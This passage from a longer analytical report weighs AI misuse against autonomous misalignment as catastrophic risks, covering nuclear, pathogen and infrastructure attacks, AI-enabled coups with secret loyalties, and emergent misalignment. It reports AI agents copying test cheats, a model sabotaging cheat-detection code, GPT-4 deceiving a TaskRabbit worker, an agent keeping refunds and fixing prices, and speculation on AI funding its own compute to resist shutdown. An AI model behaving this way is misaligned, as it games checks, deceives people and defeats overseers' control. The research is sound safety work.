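A pandemic could kill billions of people without ending humanity. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer's team at RAND, examines whether an AI with the goal of killing everyone could do so with nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

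Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to end or permanently cripple civilisation, even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live in too many places, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) likewise calls nuclear war a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one, while stressing that its consequences are highly uncertain.

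Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but something would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but much more powerful greenhouse gases could if an AI arranged their manufacture on a huge scale without inspectors noticing. The team concluded that causing extinction would be extremely difficult but could not rule it out.

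The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control of the physical systems that would do the killing
3. the ability to win human help and hide its plans for long enough
4. the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed

The list is about AI, but it applies equally well to human attackers. A doomsday cult might have the aim, and AI might help it meet the second and third requirements. Almost no group of people could meet the fourth, because they would be dying along with their victims. They would need machines that could hunt down the last survivors without human maintenance, and AI that capable would bring the danger of misalignment. On this analysis, deliberate extinction through misuse is very unlikely within five years.

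Extinction is a narrower test than permanent ruin, however. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that extinction requires the survivors to be unable to support themselves or reproduce. Eight hundred thousand people spread across the world could support themselves and reproduce but still be unable to make antibiotics or run a power station. Nobody knows whether their descendants would rebuild an industrial civilisation, though they would have books, plenty of scrap metal and perhaps thousands of years in which to do it.

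### Attacks on infrastructure

Hackers have already cut off electricity remotely. In December 2015 a group linked to Russia left about 225,000 Ukrainian customers without power. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. In 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days.

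The case for worrying is that AI could let attackers hit many targets at once. Attacking a power company takes people who understand its equipment, and few groups could find enough of them to attack 200 companies simultaneously. AI agents could do this work. Physical damage would take longest to repair. American government researchers wrecked a large generator in 2007 by sending commands to its controls, and a utility that loses its biggest transformers may wait years for replacements. A country without electricity for several months would also lose most of its running water, refrigeration and hospital care, and hundreds of thousands of people or more could die.

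States have the best chance of carrying out such an attack, but they have to fear retaliation. Ordinary cybercriminals want ransoms, which they can't easily collect from a country whose banks have stopped working. The most likely attackers are therefore governments already at war and terrorist groups that use AI to make up for the experts they lack.

Barak thinks cybersecurity probably favours defence. In his view, much software is insecure because companies can sell new features, while the cost of an unfixed flaw often falls on someone else. Hospitals and city halls can't afford staff to install every update and watch their networks all night, and employees fall for tricks. If AI makes programming almost free, companies can both add features and fix flaws, and a small charity can use AI to monitor its network around the clock. AI may eventually help programmers prove mathematically that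 large, widely used programs do what they should. He also expects defenders to benefit if they have far more computing power than attackers and use it wisely.

Like Schneier, he cautions that the short run is more dangerous because attackers may adopt AI before defenders do. People can also trick AI systems, although he expects this to get harder. Small organisations will need help, and he wants AI companies and governments to give defenders a head start.

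Barak's argument works best for software that its owner can update overnight. Many power stations and waterworks use control equipment that is decades old, and they can't cut off a city's supply whenever that equipment needs an update. He could be right about the long run even if the next five years, the period considered here, are dangerous. Attacks in that time could cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to see how the damage would be permanent, because computer attacks don't destroy engineering knowledge, and countries that still had power could send equipment and food. To make it permanent, attackers would have to disable nearly every country and keep them from recovering, which would probably mean a world war.

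### War and reckless use

War is the biggest threat in Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale. He defines misuse broadly, as any disaster that comes mainly from human decisions, so it includes recklessness as well as malice. His ratings are as follows:

| Kind of disaster | Plausibility | Severity |
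|---|---|---|
| War caused or worsened by AI | Moderate | High |
| Stable totalitarian rule over most of the world | Low | Moderate to high |
| "Decay", in which society becomes steadily more fragile | High | Moderate to low |

Martin says he scored his scenarios by intuition and initial judgement, drawing partly on a survey that asked researchers how an AI catastrophe would come about. Going by the medians, the researchers gave around 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other" scenarios rather than to AI takeover, but they rated their confidence in their answers at only 2 out of 7.

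He ranks war first because it has a clear path to mass destruction. AI could also give governments new reasons to fight. If a country believes its rival is about to gain a permanent military lead, it may attack while it still can. Automated command systems could misjudge an opponent's move, and better surveillance could make a country fear losing its nuclear weapons and use them early.

RAND and Scouras both doubt that even a full nuclear war would end humanity. Martin's scenario avoids this objection by adding new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones. But he classes advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit as long-term risks, and only biological weapons and cyberattacks as near-term. So within five years, war is a strong candidate for the worst catastrophe but a much weaker one for an existential disaster.

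Martin classes reckless use as decay. In one of his stories, companies rush unreliable AI into medicine, social work and diplomacy because it is profitable. The errors add to unrest and make governments less competent, until nobody can control the spread of more dangerous AI. Martin thinks decay is likely but, much as with unintended collapse, sees no obvious path from it to an existential catastrophe. His one exception is a world where anyone can get dangerous weapons, which is Bostrom's vulnerable world.

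### A seizure of power

A small group could cripple civilisation permanently without killing many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar share Amodei's fear that AI will let rulers stop depending on people who might refuse orders. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, members got in and voted the order down, and martial law ended within hours. Robots and AI officials loyal only to the president might have carried out his orders without hesitation.

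Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him alone. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to the models it helps create, including ones used by the army and the government. A few people could also have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

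The plotters would be heads of state, generals or the leaders of AI companies, so *n* in the formula for many actors is small. But *p* may be much larger, because these jobs attract people who want power. To use invented figures again, if there were 50 such people and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 5% a year. An attempt by someone who already commands an army is also more likely to succeed than one by a lone terrorist.

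Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let auditors search for secret loyalties, and share the strongest capabilities among several independent groups. Barak shares their fear of concentrated power but thinks relying on an AI's good character is "doomed to fail". A model working on classified material can't talk to neighbours or read the news, so it may lack the information to recognise that it is being used in a coup. He also doesn't want machines to decide when to disobey a government. He would give courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens capable AI systems of their own to keep watch on those in power. He worries that courts and legislatures are adopting AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to restrain.

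The coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the new rulers could never be removed. Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, insiders turned on him, the public revolted or a foreign army won. The autonomous weapons and surveillance that Bales describes could prevent a revolt or a palace coup, and an AI system could go on enforcing the dictator's wishes after his death. Foreign powers could still threaten a dictator who controlled only one country, so humanity as a whole would lose its future only if he conquered them or similar regimes took over everywhere else. Martin rates the plausibility of this outcome as low, partly because totalitarian states have been rare. Of all the routes here, a coup has the clearest explanation of why the damage might last, but it requires AI that can replace armies and bureaucracies.

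Restricting the strongest AI to a few vetted groups to prevent a pandemic could make a coup easier, because it concentrates power, as Kapoor and Narayanan warned. Barak sees the same conflict and thinks neither extreme is likely to work. He favours restricting AI only where the risks are specific and measurable, for example by blocking help with biological weapons, and letting as many people as possible use it for everything else.

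## How human failings and autonomous AI make each other worse

A general who seizes power with an army of AI soldiers is misusing AI. If the soldiers also have aims of their own, it may be hard to tell whether the general or the machines have taken over, and the difference may not matter to the people they rule. Some writers conclude from such cases that dividing the danger into misuse and misalignment is a mistake. Others keep the division but argue that each danger increases the other. Careless or dishonest people can remove the checks that would catch a misaligned system, and a system that cheats can do more damage when the people using it don't check its work closely.

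### Objections to the two-way split

Richard Ngo, who has done research at OpenAI, suggests dropping the distinction between human misuse and autonomous AI in his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He argues that a simple tool is easy to distinguish from its user, but misusing an agent means telling it to act autonomously. Suppose a terrorist orders one agent to shut down a power station, and another agent decides to do so by itself. Both agents then look for a weakness, steal passwords and avoid detection, so the attacks differ only in how they began.

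Ngo finds the same overlap in the defences. A company needs many of the same tools to watch for criminal customers as for disobedient agents. An AI that behaves well until it has a chance to act against its developers resembles one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that somebody planted to change its behaviour. In both cases, developers have to find the rare input that triggers the bad behaviour. A coded message from one AI that makes another misbehave is much like a jailbreak, a request that a person words to get past a model's safeguards.

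Ngo thinks it matters more who the attackers are and how large they are. A government might restrict openly available models to make it harder for terrorists to build biological weapons. But armed forces have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have powerful AI even if open models are restricted. Against them, open models might do more good by helping defenders. Ngo wants researchers and governments to look for "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. He says it often makes no difference who is in charge of such a group.

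*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, by AI safety researcher David Krueger, criticizes the older division between accidents and misuse. Krueger objects that "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses a company that took an obvious gamble. He also objects that "misuse" suggests somebody wanted the disaster, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects most of the existential risk to come from fairly ordinary selfishness, with people accepting some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves.

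Several readers replied that people are often blamed for accidents. One noted that President Carter's commission on "the Accident at Three Mile Island" assigned plenty of blame. Another suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness", but a third thought this would backfire, because engineers would decide that they didn't feel reckless and stop worrying. Part of this disagreement is only about wording. Nobody in the discussion refuted Krueger's underlying point that a developer's good intentions are weak evidence of how much risk the developer is taking.

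A disaster can also require both a selfish person and a misaligned machine. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, imagines a businessman, Bob, deciding whether to buy an AI strategy planner that will save his struggling firm. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually use all the resources in the universe to keep 21st-century businesses thriving, and the future is worthless. Bob gets what he wanted, but his choice harms people he will never meet. Grace's story takes centuries, but a manager today makes a similar choice by running a profitable agent while knowing that it sometimes breaks into strangers' computers.

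The main reply is that different causes need different remedies, which is the reason Shah and colleagues gave for their scheme. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers the ways an AI disaster could unfold and the barriers that might stop it. It keeps misuse and misalignment separate because merging them into one quantity would hide where people could intervene. A model that helps a poisoner may be following its instructions perfectly, so training it to follow instructions better won't help. For mixed cases, one of Krueger's readers proposed asking whether the people behind the system could get what they intended. By that test, a would-be dictator who loses control of his AI belongs with the accidents, since his plans no longer affect the outcome.

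This reply justifies keeping the split when choosing safeguards, though Ngo is right that some safeguards serve both purposes. It doesn't justify estimating the two risks separately and adding them up, because the risk from misaligned AI depends partly on how honestly and carefully people test it, and the same greed and haste that produce fraud and carelessness affect that testing.

### Hurried tests

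A company that releases a model before its rivals gains customers and investors. If it shortens its safety tests to do so, it is less likely to notice misalignment, particularly the kinds that appear only in long tasks or unusual conditions. Commercial pressure can therefore lead a company to release a model to the public with a fault that its developers might have fixed.

There is good evidence that human failings make autonomous AI riskier. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to assess its latest models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That month it also revised its safety framework to allow weaker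 requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival, but the clause still allows one company's carelessness to lower the standard at another.

The second half is harder to show, because nobody can rerun a release with a longer test. More testing doesn't always help, either. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and running that test for another month would have given the agents more time to do damage. OpenAI needed better supervision, including people with the time and authority to act on the June warning. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that competition doesn't always reduce safety. Customers want agents that don't delete their files, and a company that may have to pay for the damage has a reason to check its agents first.

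### False assurances

A false claim about safety can do more harm than an untested product, because other people rely on the claim and relax their own precautions. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example from outside AI. Boeing fitted the aircraft with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the American aviation regulator about when the software could operate. (A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors tried.) The misinformed regulator took MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and airlines left it out of their manuals and training. In 2018 and 2019 faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights. The crews fought a system that nobody had properly explained to them, and 346 people died.

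The deception about MCAS weakened the regulator's scrutiny, the manual and the pilots' training at once, although they looked like three separate protections. MCAS had no hidden aim, so this was not misalignment, but a false report about an AI agent could work the same way. A hospital might give the agent more access because an auditor had approved it, an insurer might skip its own inspection, and staff might stop reading the agent's logs.

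A company can mislead people by publishing only its best test results, even if every number is accurate. If an agent misbehaves in half of all safety tests and its developer runs five independent tests, the chance that at least one comes out clean is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. Meta did something similar with performance in April 2025, when it promoted its Llama 4 model with a leaderboard score from an experimental version that differed from the one it released. A developer could likewise report safety results from a version it doesn't release.

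Even an honest company can wrongly assure others that its model is safe if the model behaves well only during tests, and commercial pressure makes the company less inclined to question good test results.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can catch problems that formal tests miss, if they feel free to report them. In October 2026 a public dispute arose over OpenAI's treatment of three safety researchers and whether its staff still felt free to report problems. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that took part in it.

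OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because a thorough investigation found that they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

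The researchers gave their side in an open letter and in posts on X. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He responds that talking to METR was his job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni add in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was still working out its policies for such an investigation while it was under way.

Wang says she heard she was fired for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and when she no longer needed access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She later clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents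 and that board members and senior executives knew about the work. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three deny leaking a story about models that are harder to monitor to the news site The Information.

Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter, and both accounts could be partly true. People can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, especially if the rule is unclear. OpenAI also has good reasons to guard its information, because thieves who learned how its models work could build or misuse dangerous systems of their own. Strict secrecy therefore protects against misuse, even if it makes outside checks on misalignment harder.

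The letter's main warning is that the dismissals will frighten the people who remain. That could happen even if OpenAI acted fairly, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with outsiders are still safe. So far the evidence for this is mainly the three researchers' word that former colleagues have become afraid to speak.

They also warn that models are becoming harder to monitor. Investigators learned the July agents' motives from the reasoning the agents wrote down, and Korbak had been investigating why this method worked less well on OpenAI's Astra models. The three want companies to reject any further development that makes monitoring harder, for as long as the companies rely on monitoring for safety. Commercial pressure would work against such a promise if a less readable design proved more capable.

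### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

People can make a model misaligned in many ways by training it to do one bad thing. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model extra training. In their 6,000 examples, an assistant answered requests for code with code that contained security flaws, without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. It gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did.

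Betley and colleagues then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned from the same flawed code, but the wider misbehaviour, which they called emergent misalignment, almost disappeared. The harm therefore seems to have come less from the code than from what it implied about the assistant, which in the first version was quietly sabotaging its users.

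Many other kinds of training can cause misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists bad advice in a range of fields, reward hacking on harmless tasks, and collections of examples that look innocent individually. Bad financial advice is the most relevant to grift. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. A firm that trained a chatbot to push reckless investments might want only higher commissions and still end up with a system that behaves badly in other ways.

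The same experiment shows that a partial repair can look complete. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity as it answered, in a direction associated with honesty. This raised its honesty score to 74.6% or 79.4%, depending on the method, which was higher than before the bad training. But the model still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. A buyer who tested only for honesty would have thought the problem was solved. Domingues and colleagues describe other repairs after which the misbehaviour returns only in particular contexts.

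Emergent misalignment can also damage the tools that people use to find it. In the Anthropic experiment that Amodei described, a model learned to cheat and then misbehaved more widely. When researchers asked it to help with code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The original fault was human, since developers had left training tasks open to cheating. If a company had used that model to check its successors, they could have ended up with the same fault.

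Measuring the effect is difficult. Many researchers have asked a model a few dozen questions or fewer, then had another AI grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items to study eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. Those models showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, which is strong evidence that the harmful answers cause the effect. But models with nearly identical overall scores could misbehave in very different ways, so a buyer can't tell from one percentage whether to expect deception, discrimination or help with weapons.

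*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of narrow, harmful training varied greatly from question to question. Activity inside the model before that training helped to predict which of its answers would later go wrong, so it might serve as an early warning. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

In most of this work, researchers deliberately train models on bad examples and then look at what the models write. Criminals who fine-tune open models to cheat people will probably sometimes make those models less obedient to the criminals too, but this is an inference. A chatbot that praises violence when asked about its wishes might still carry out a fraud exactly as instructed.

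### When a cheat gets accepted

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any new training. Vaid ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems, counting an agent once for each round it worked. He set out his methods and predictions before each experiment so that he could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The agents used six commercial models, though about 80% ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

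Each problem came with a faulty test that a program could pass only by giving a wrong answer. The instructions prohibited any trick for getting round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing, or by reporting the fault. Agents that cheated wrote code that gave the wrong answer in the cases the faulty test checked.

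Some agents worked alone, while others could open a record of what their teammates had submitted. An automatic label marked each entry as accepted or rejected, depending only on whether it passed the visible tests. The main results come from several of the experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
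| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

All the agents were shown a rule against cheating. Those in new teams had no cheat to copy, yet 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

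Human carelessness did much of the damage, because somebody wrote a bad test and an automatic system approved whatever passed it. Agents treated the approval as permission and often cited it in their written reasoning. They copied rejected cheats less often but still did so, partly because a rejected cheat showed them a method. In one experiment, the AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the approval.

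Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent named the fault in the team's chat before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of the agents cheated. When the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% did. A second warning also helped. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after a second.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network and did not label any submissions. Over the three rounds after the cheat first appeared, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30%, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, compared with 2% for the others. But when the same networks worked on a second problem, all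 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The cheating could carry over to a new task. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next one in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%. This behaviour mostly disappears when the conversation ends, because the underlying model hasn't changed. It might last if a company trained its next model on work that its systems had wrongly accepted, but Vaid leaves that question open.

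These results make it more plausible that imitation helped draw so many agents into the July attack. They don't prove it, because every task was a small programming problem and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Not every model has this weakness. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Criminals' agents and agents' crimes

A company that finds its agent misbehaving can cut off the agent's access and call in investigators. A criminal who runs an agent on rented or stolen machines has fewer ways to stop it and good reasons not to ask for help. The criminal may also have given it passwords, money and instructions to avoid detection. If the agent then went beyond its orders, it would already have much of what it would need to avoid being shut down.

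Criminals already give agents tools and harmful tasks, as the attacks on Taiwan and on airlines showed. An agent of this kind escaping its owner's control is still hypothetical, but people will certainly give agents harmful goals. In April 2023 somebody gave an early agent, ChaosGPT, the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the internet for nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, and it was harmless only because it was incompetent.

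A misaligned system might also commit crimes to pay for its own computing power. If a server that can run a capable agent costs $25 an hour, or $219,000 a year, the $25.6 million that fraudsters took from Arup would pay for more than 100 such servers for a year. The agent would then no longer depend on its developer's machines, so turning them off would not stop it.

Parts of this scenario have occurred separately. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business settings, told Claude Opus 4.6 to make as much money as it could from a simulated vending machine. It promised a customer a refund but kept the money, and it fixed prices with its competitors. The model showed signs of detecting that the business was simulated, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat real customers.

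People have also willingly given money to agents. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. Enthusiasts later sent the bot a new cryptocurrency. It then promoted the currency, whose total market value briefly passed $1 billion. The bot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of its wallet.

People might also help a misaligned system directly. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. Humans had set the task and helped to carry it out. Some people would help without being deceived because they are fond of an AI. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Nothing suggests that the model arranged the protests,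 but a system that wanted to avoid replacement could exploit the same attachment. A system with money could also bribe people who did not ask where it came from.

An AI system that could steal money, launder it, rent computers and survive attempts to remove it would be a serious danger, but the evidence for these abilities comes from separate cases, most of which involved human help. Banks ask for identity documents, cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail, and accomplices can inform on an AI employer just as they can on a human one. Careless banks and corrupt officials would weaken these defences and could make such a system harder to stop.

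### Why shared causes matter most

An invented example shows how much these links can add to the risk. Suppose a new agent has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Before release, it must pass an internal safety test and an outside audit. Each check misses a dangerous agent 10% of the time, and the two fail independently. The chance that the agent is dangerous and passes both checks is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%.

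Now suppose that commercial pressure makes both checks much worse, or that they both rely on one audit report that somebody may have falsified:

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of releasing a dangerous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful, independent checks | 10% × 10% × 10% | 0.1% |
| Pressure makes each check fail half the time | 10% × 50% × 50% | 2.5% |
| A falsified audit makes both fail together half the time | 10% × 50% | 5% |

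Pressure multiplies the risk by 25, and the falsified audit doubles it again. Each check fails half the time in both the pressure case and the falsified-audit case, so someone who examined the checks one at a time would see no difference between the two. But independent checks often fail on different occasions, so that one catches what the other missed, which can't happen when the checks share a cause of failure.

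Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem if they all rely on the same falsified audit. Given the same 10% chance that the agent is dangerous, ten independent checks that each failed half the time would let a dangerous agent through in only about one in 10,000 releases. If all ten relied on the falsified audit, they would still let one through in 5% of releases. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that having many approvals is little comfort when they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption.

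Even a rare shared failure can dominate the total. Let *d* be the chance that the agent is dangerous, *c* the chance that a shared cause disables both checks, and *f* the chance that each check fails otherwise. The risk is then:

*d* × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*²]

With *d* and *f* at 10%, a 5% chance of a falsified audit raises the risk from 0.1% to about 0.6%. Making both checks ten times as reliable would lower it only to 0.5%. Halving the chance of falsification would lower it to about 0.35%. In this example, a regulator would do better to investigate auditors' honesty than to pay for more reliable tests.

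Both checks can also fail for reasons other than dishonesty. If a misaligned model can recognise tests, it may pass both however honest the testers are. A company might also use the same AI system to run its internal test and to help its auditor read the results. This doesn't always lead to failure. Vaid's AI reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it judged and still rejected nearly every cheat. But he had told it what to look for, or at least given it code with obvious faults, and the agents and the reviewer might both miss a subtler one.

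The human failings that weaken checks can also make agents more likely to be dangerous. In a hypothetical example, every agent goes through two independent checks. Half of all agents come from careful companies, where 2% are dangerous and each check fails 10% of the time. The other half come from hasty companies, where 18% are dangerous and each check fails 50% of the time. On average, 10% of agents are dangerous and a check fails 30% of the time. Multiplying those averages gives a 0.9% risk that an agent is dangerous and passes both checks. The true figure is about 2.3%, and almost all of it comes from the hasty companies. An estimate based on typical models and safeguards would miss most of the danger, because the worst agents tend to come from the companies least able to catch them.

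## How to weigh the two

People who rank the dangers differently may disagree about what AI will do or about what matters most, and evidence can settle only the first kind of disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in eight years of Lex Fridman's long podcast interviews with AI researchers and executives. They used language models to pick out each guest's conclusions about AI and the reasoning behind them. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. They then used the models to compare optimists' reasoning with pessimists' and look for root disagreements, those that did not follow from another disagreement.

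About 40% of the roots concerned causes, or how one thing would lead to another. Forecasts made up 26%, current facts 19%, values only 11%, and definitions the rest. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and a large population of good AI systems to make failures recoverable, while Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

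Fridman's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the pairs never debated each other. Speakers often don't state their values, so the models had to infer about two fifths of the value judgements they recorded. The models found many more disagreements about values when guests discussed AI companions, which suggests the method can detect them. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196, but that check did not cover the later step, in which the models identified where two speakers' reasoning diverged.

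The study's larger limitation for this question is that it compares optimists with pessimists, and a pessimist may fear terrorists, machines or both. Still, the result fits the arguments on each side, since those who put misuse first mostly expect people to keep control of AI, while those who put misalignment first mostly expect people to lose it. Koçak and colleagues note that in an earlier project, where experts with opposing views argued for months, the dispute also stemmed from different views about causes and forecasts. Those experts' views barely converged, so a disagreement that evidence could in principle settle can still last a long time.

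### Likelihood, expected harm and effort

People who agree on every probability can still rank the dangers differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse has a 90% chance of killing 10,000 people and that misaligned AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. Misuse is 90 times as likely, but its expected toll is 9,000 deaths, against 80 million for misaligned AI.

The order can change again when a funder is deciding how to spend money. Suppose $100 million would halve the chance of the misuse disaster, saving 4,500 lives on average. If nobody knows how to make advanced AI safer, the same money spent on alignment would save no one, and misuse should get all of it. But alignment research would only have to lower the 1% chance by about one in 1.8 million to save as many lives. No one could measure an improvement that small, so the funder would have to judge the quality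 of the research instead.

The 1% is a guess, and a low enough figure would put misuse ahead again. But a funder who ignores the risk because its probability is uncertain is in effect treating that probability as close to zero. It is more sensible to try a range of probabilities and see whether the order changes.

Multiplying probability by deaths causes more trouble when people count future generations. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, perhaps trillions of people. Someone who gives those lives full weight can justify spending almost anything to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, while someone who counts only people alive today would expect eight deaths from that chance. This is a disagreement about values, and it could matter a great deal to a budget.

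### What the surveys found

Two older surveys still shape the debate. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published one of them in 2021, and Martin later used it for his ratings. Clarke and his colleagues asked AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it had probably happened. No single scenario dominated. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers can be used to compare possible causes but not to estimate how likely any of them is.

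The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said about 3%, and the median superforecaster said about 0.4%. The organisers did not separate misuse from loss of control. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more, which is a reason not to trust their lower figure more.

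*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful newer survey for comparing the dangers. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years, first if governments and companies took no new measures and then if they took "pragmatic" ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

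| Risk | Chance with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks, the main category for deliberate attacks, are about four points ahead of misaligned AI, but the order is uncertain because their 95% confidence interval runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The top category, dangerous capabilities, doesn't help to separate misuse from autonomous AI, since these capabilities can do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. The categories also can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several of them.

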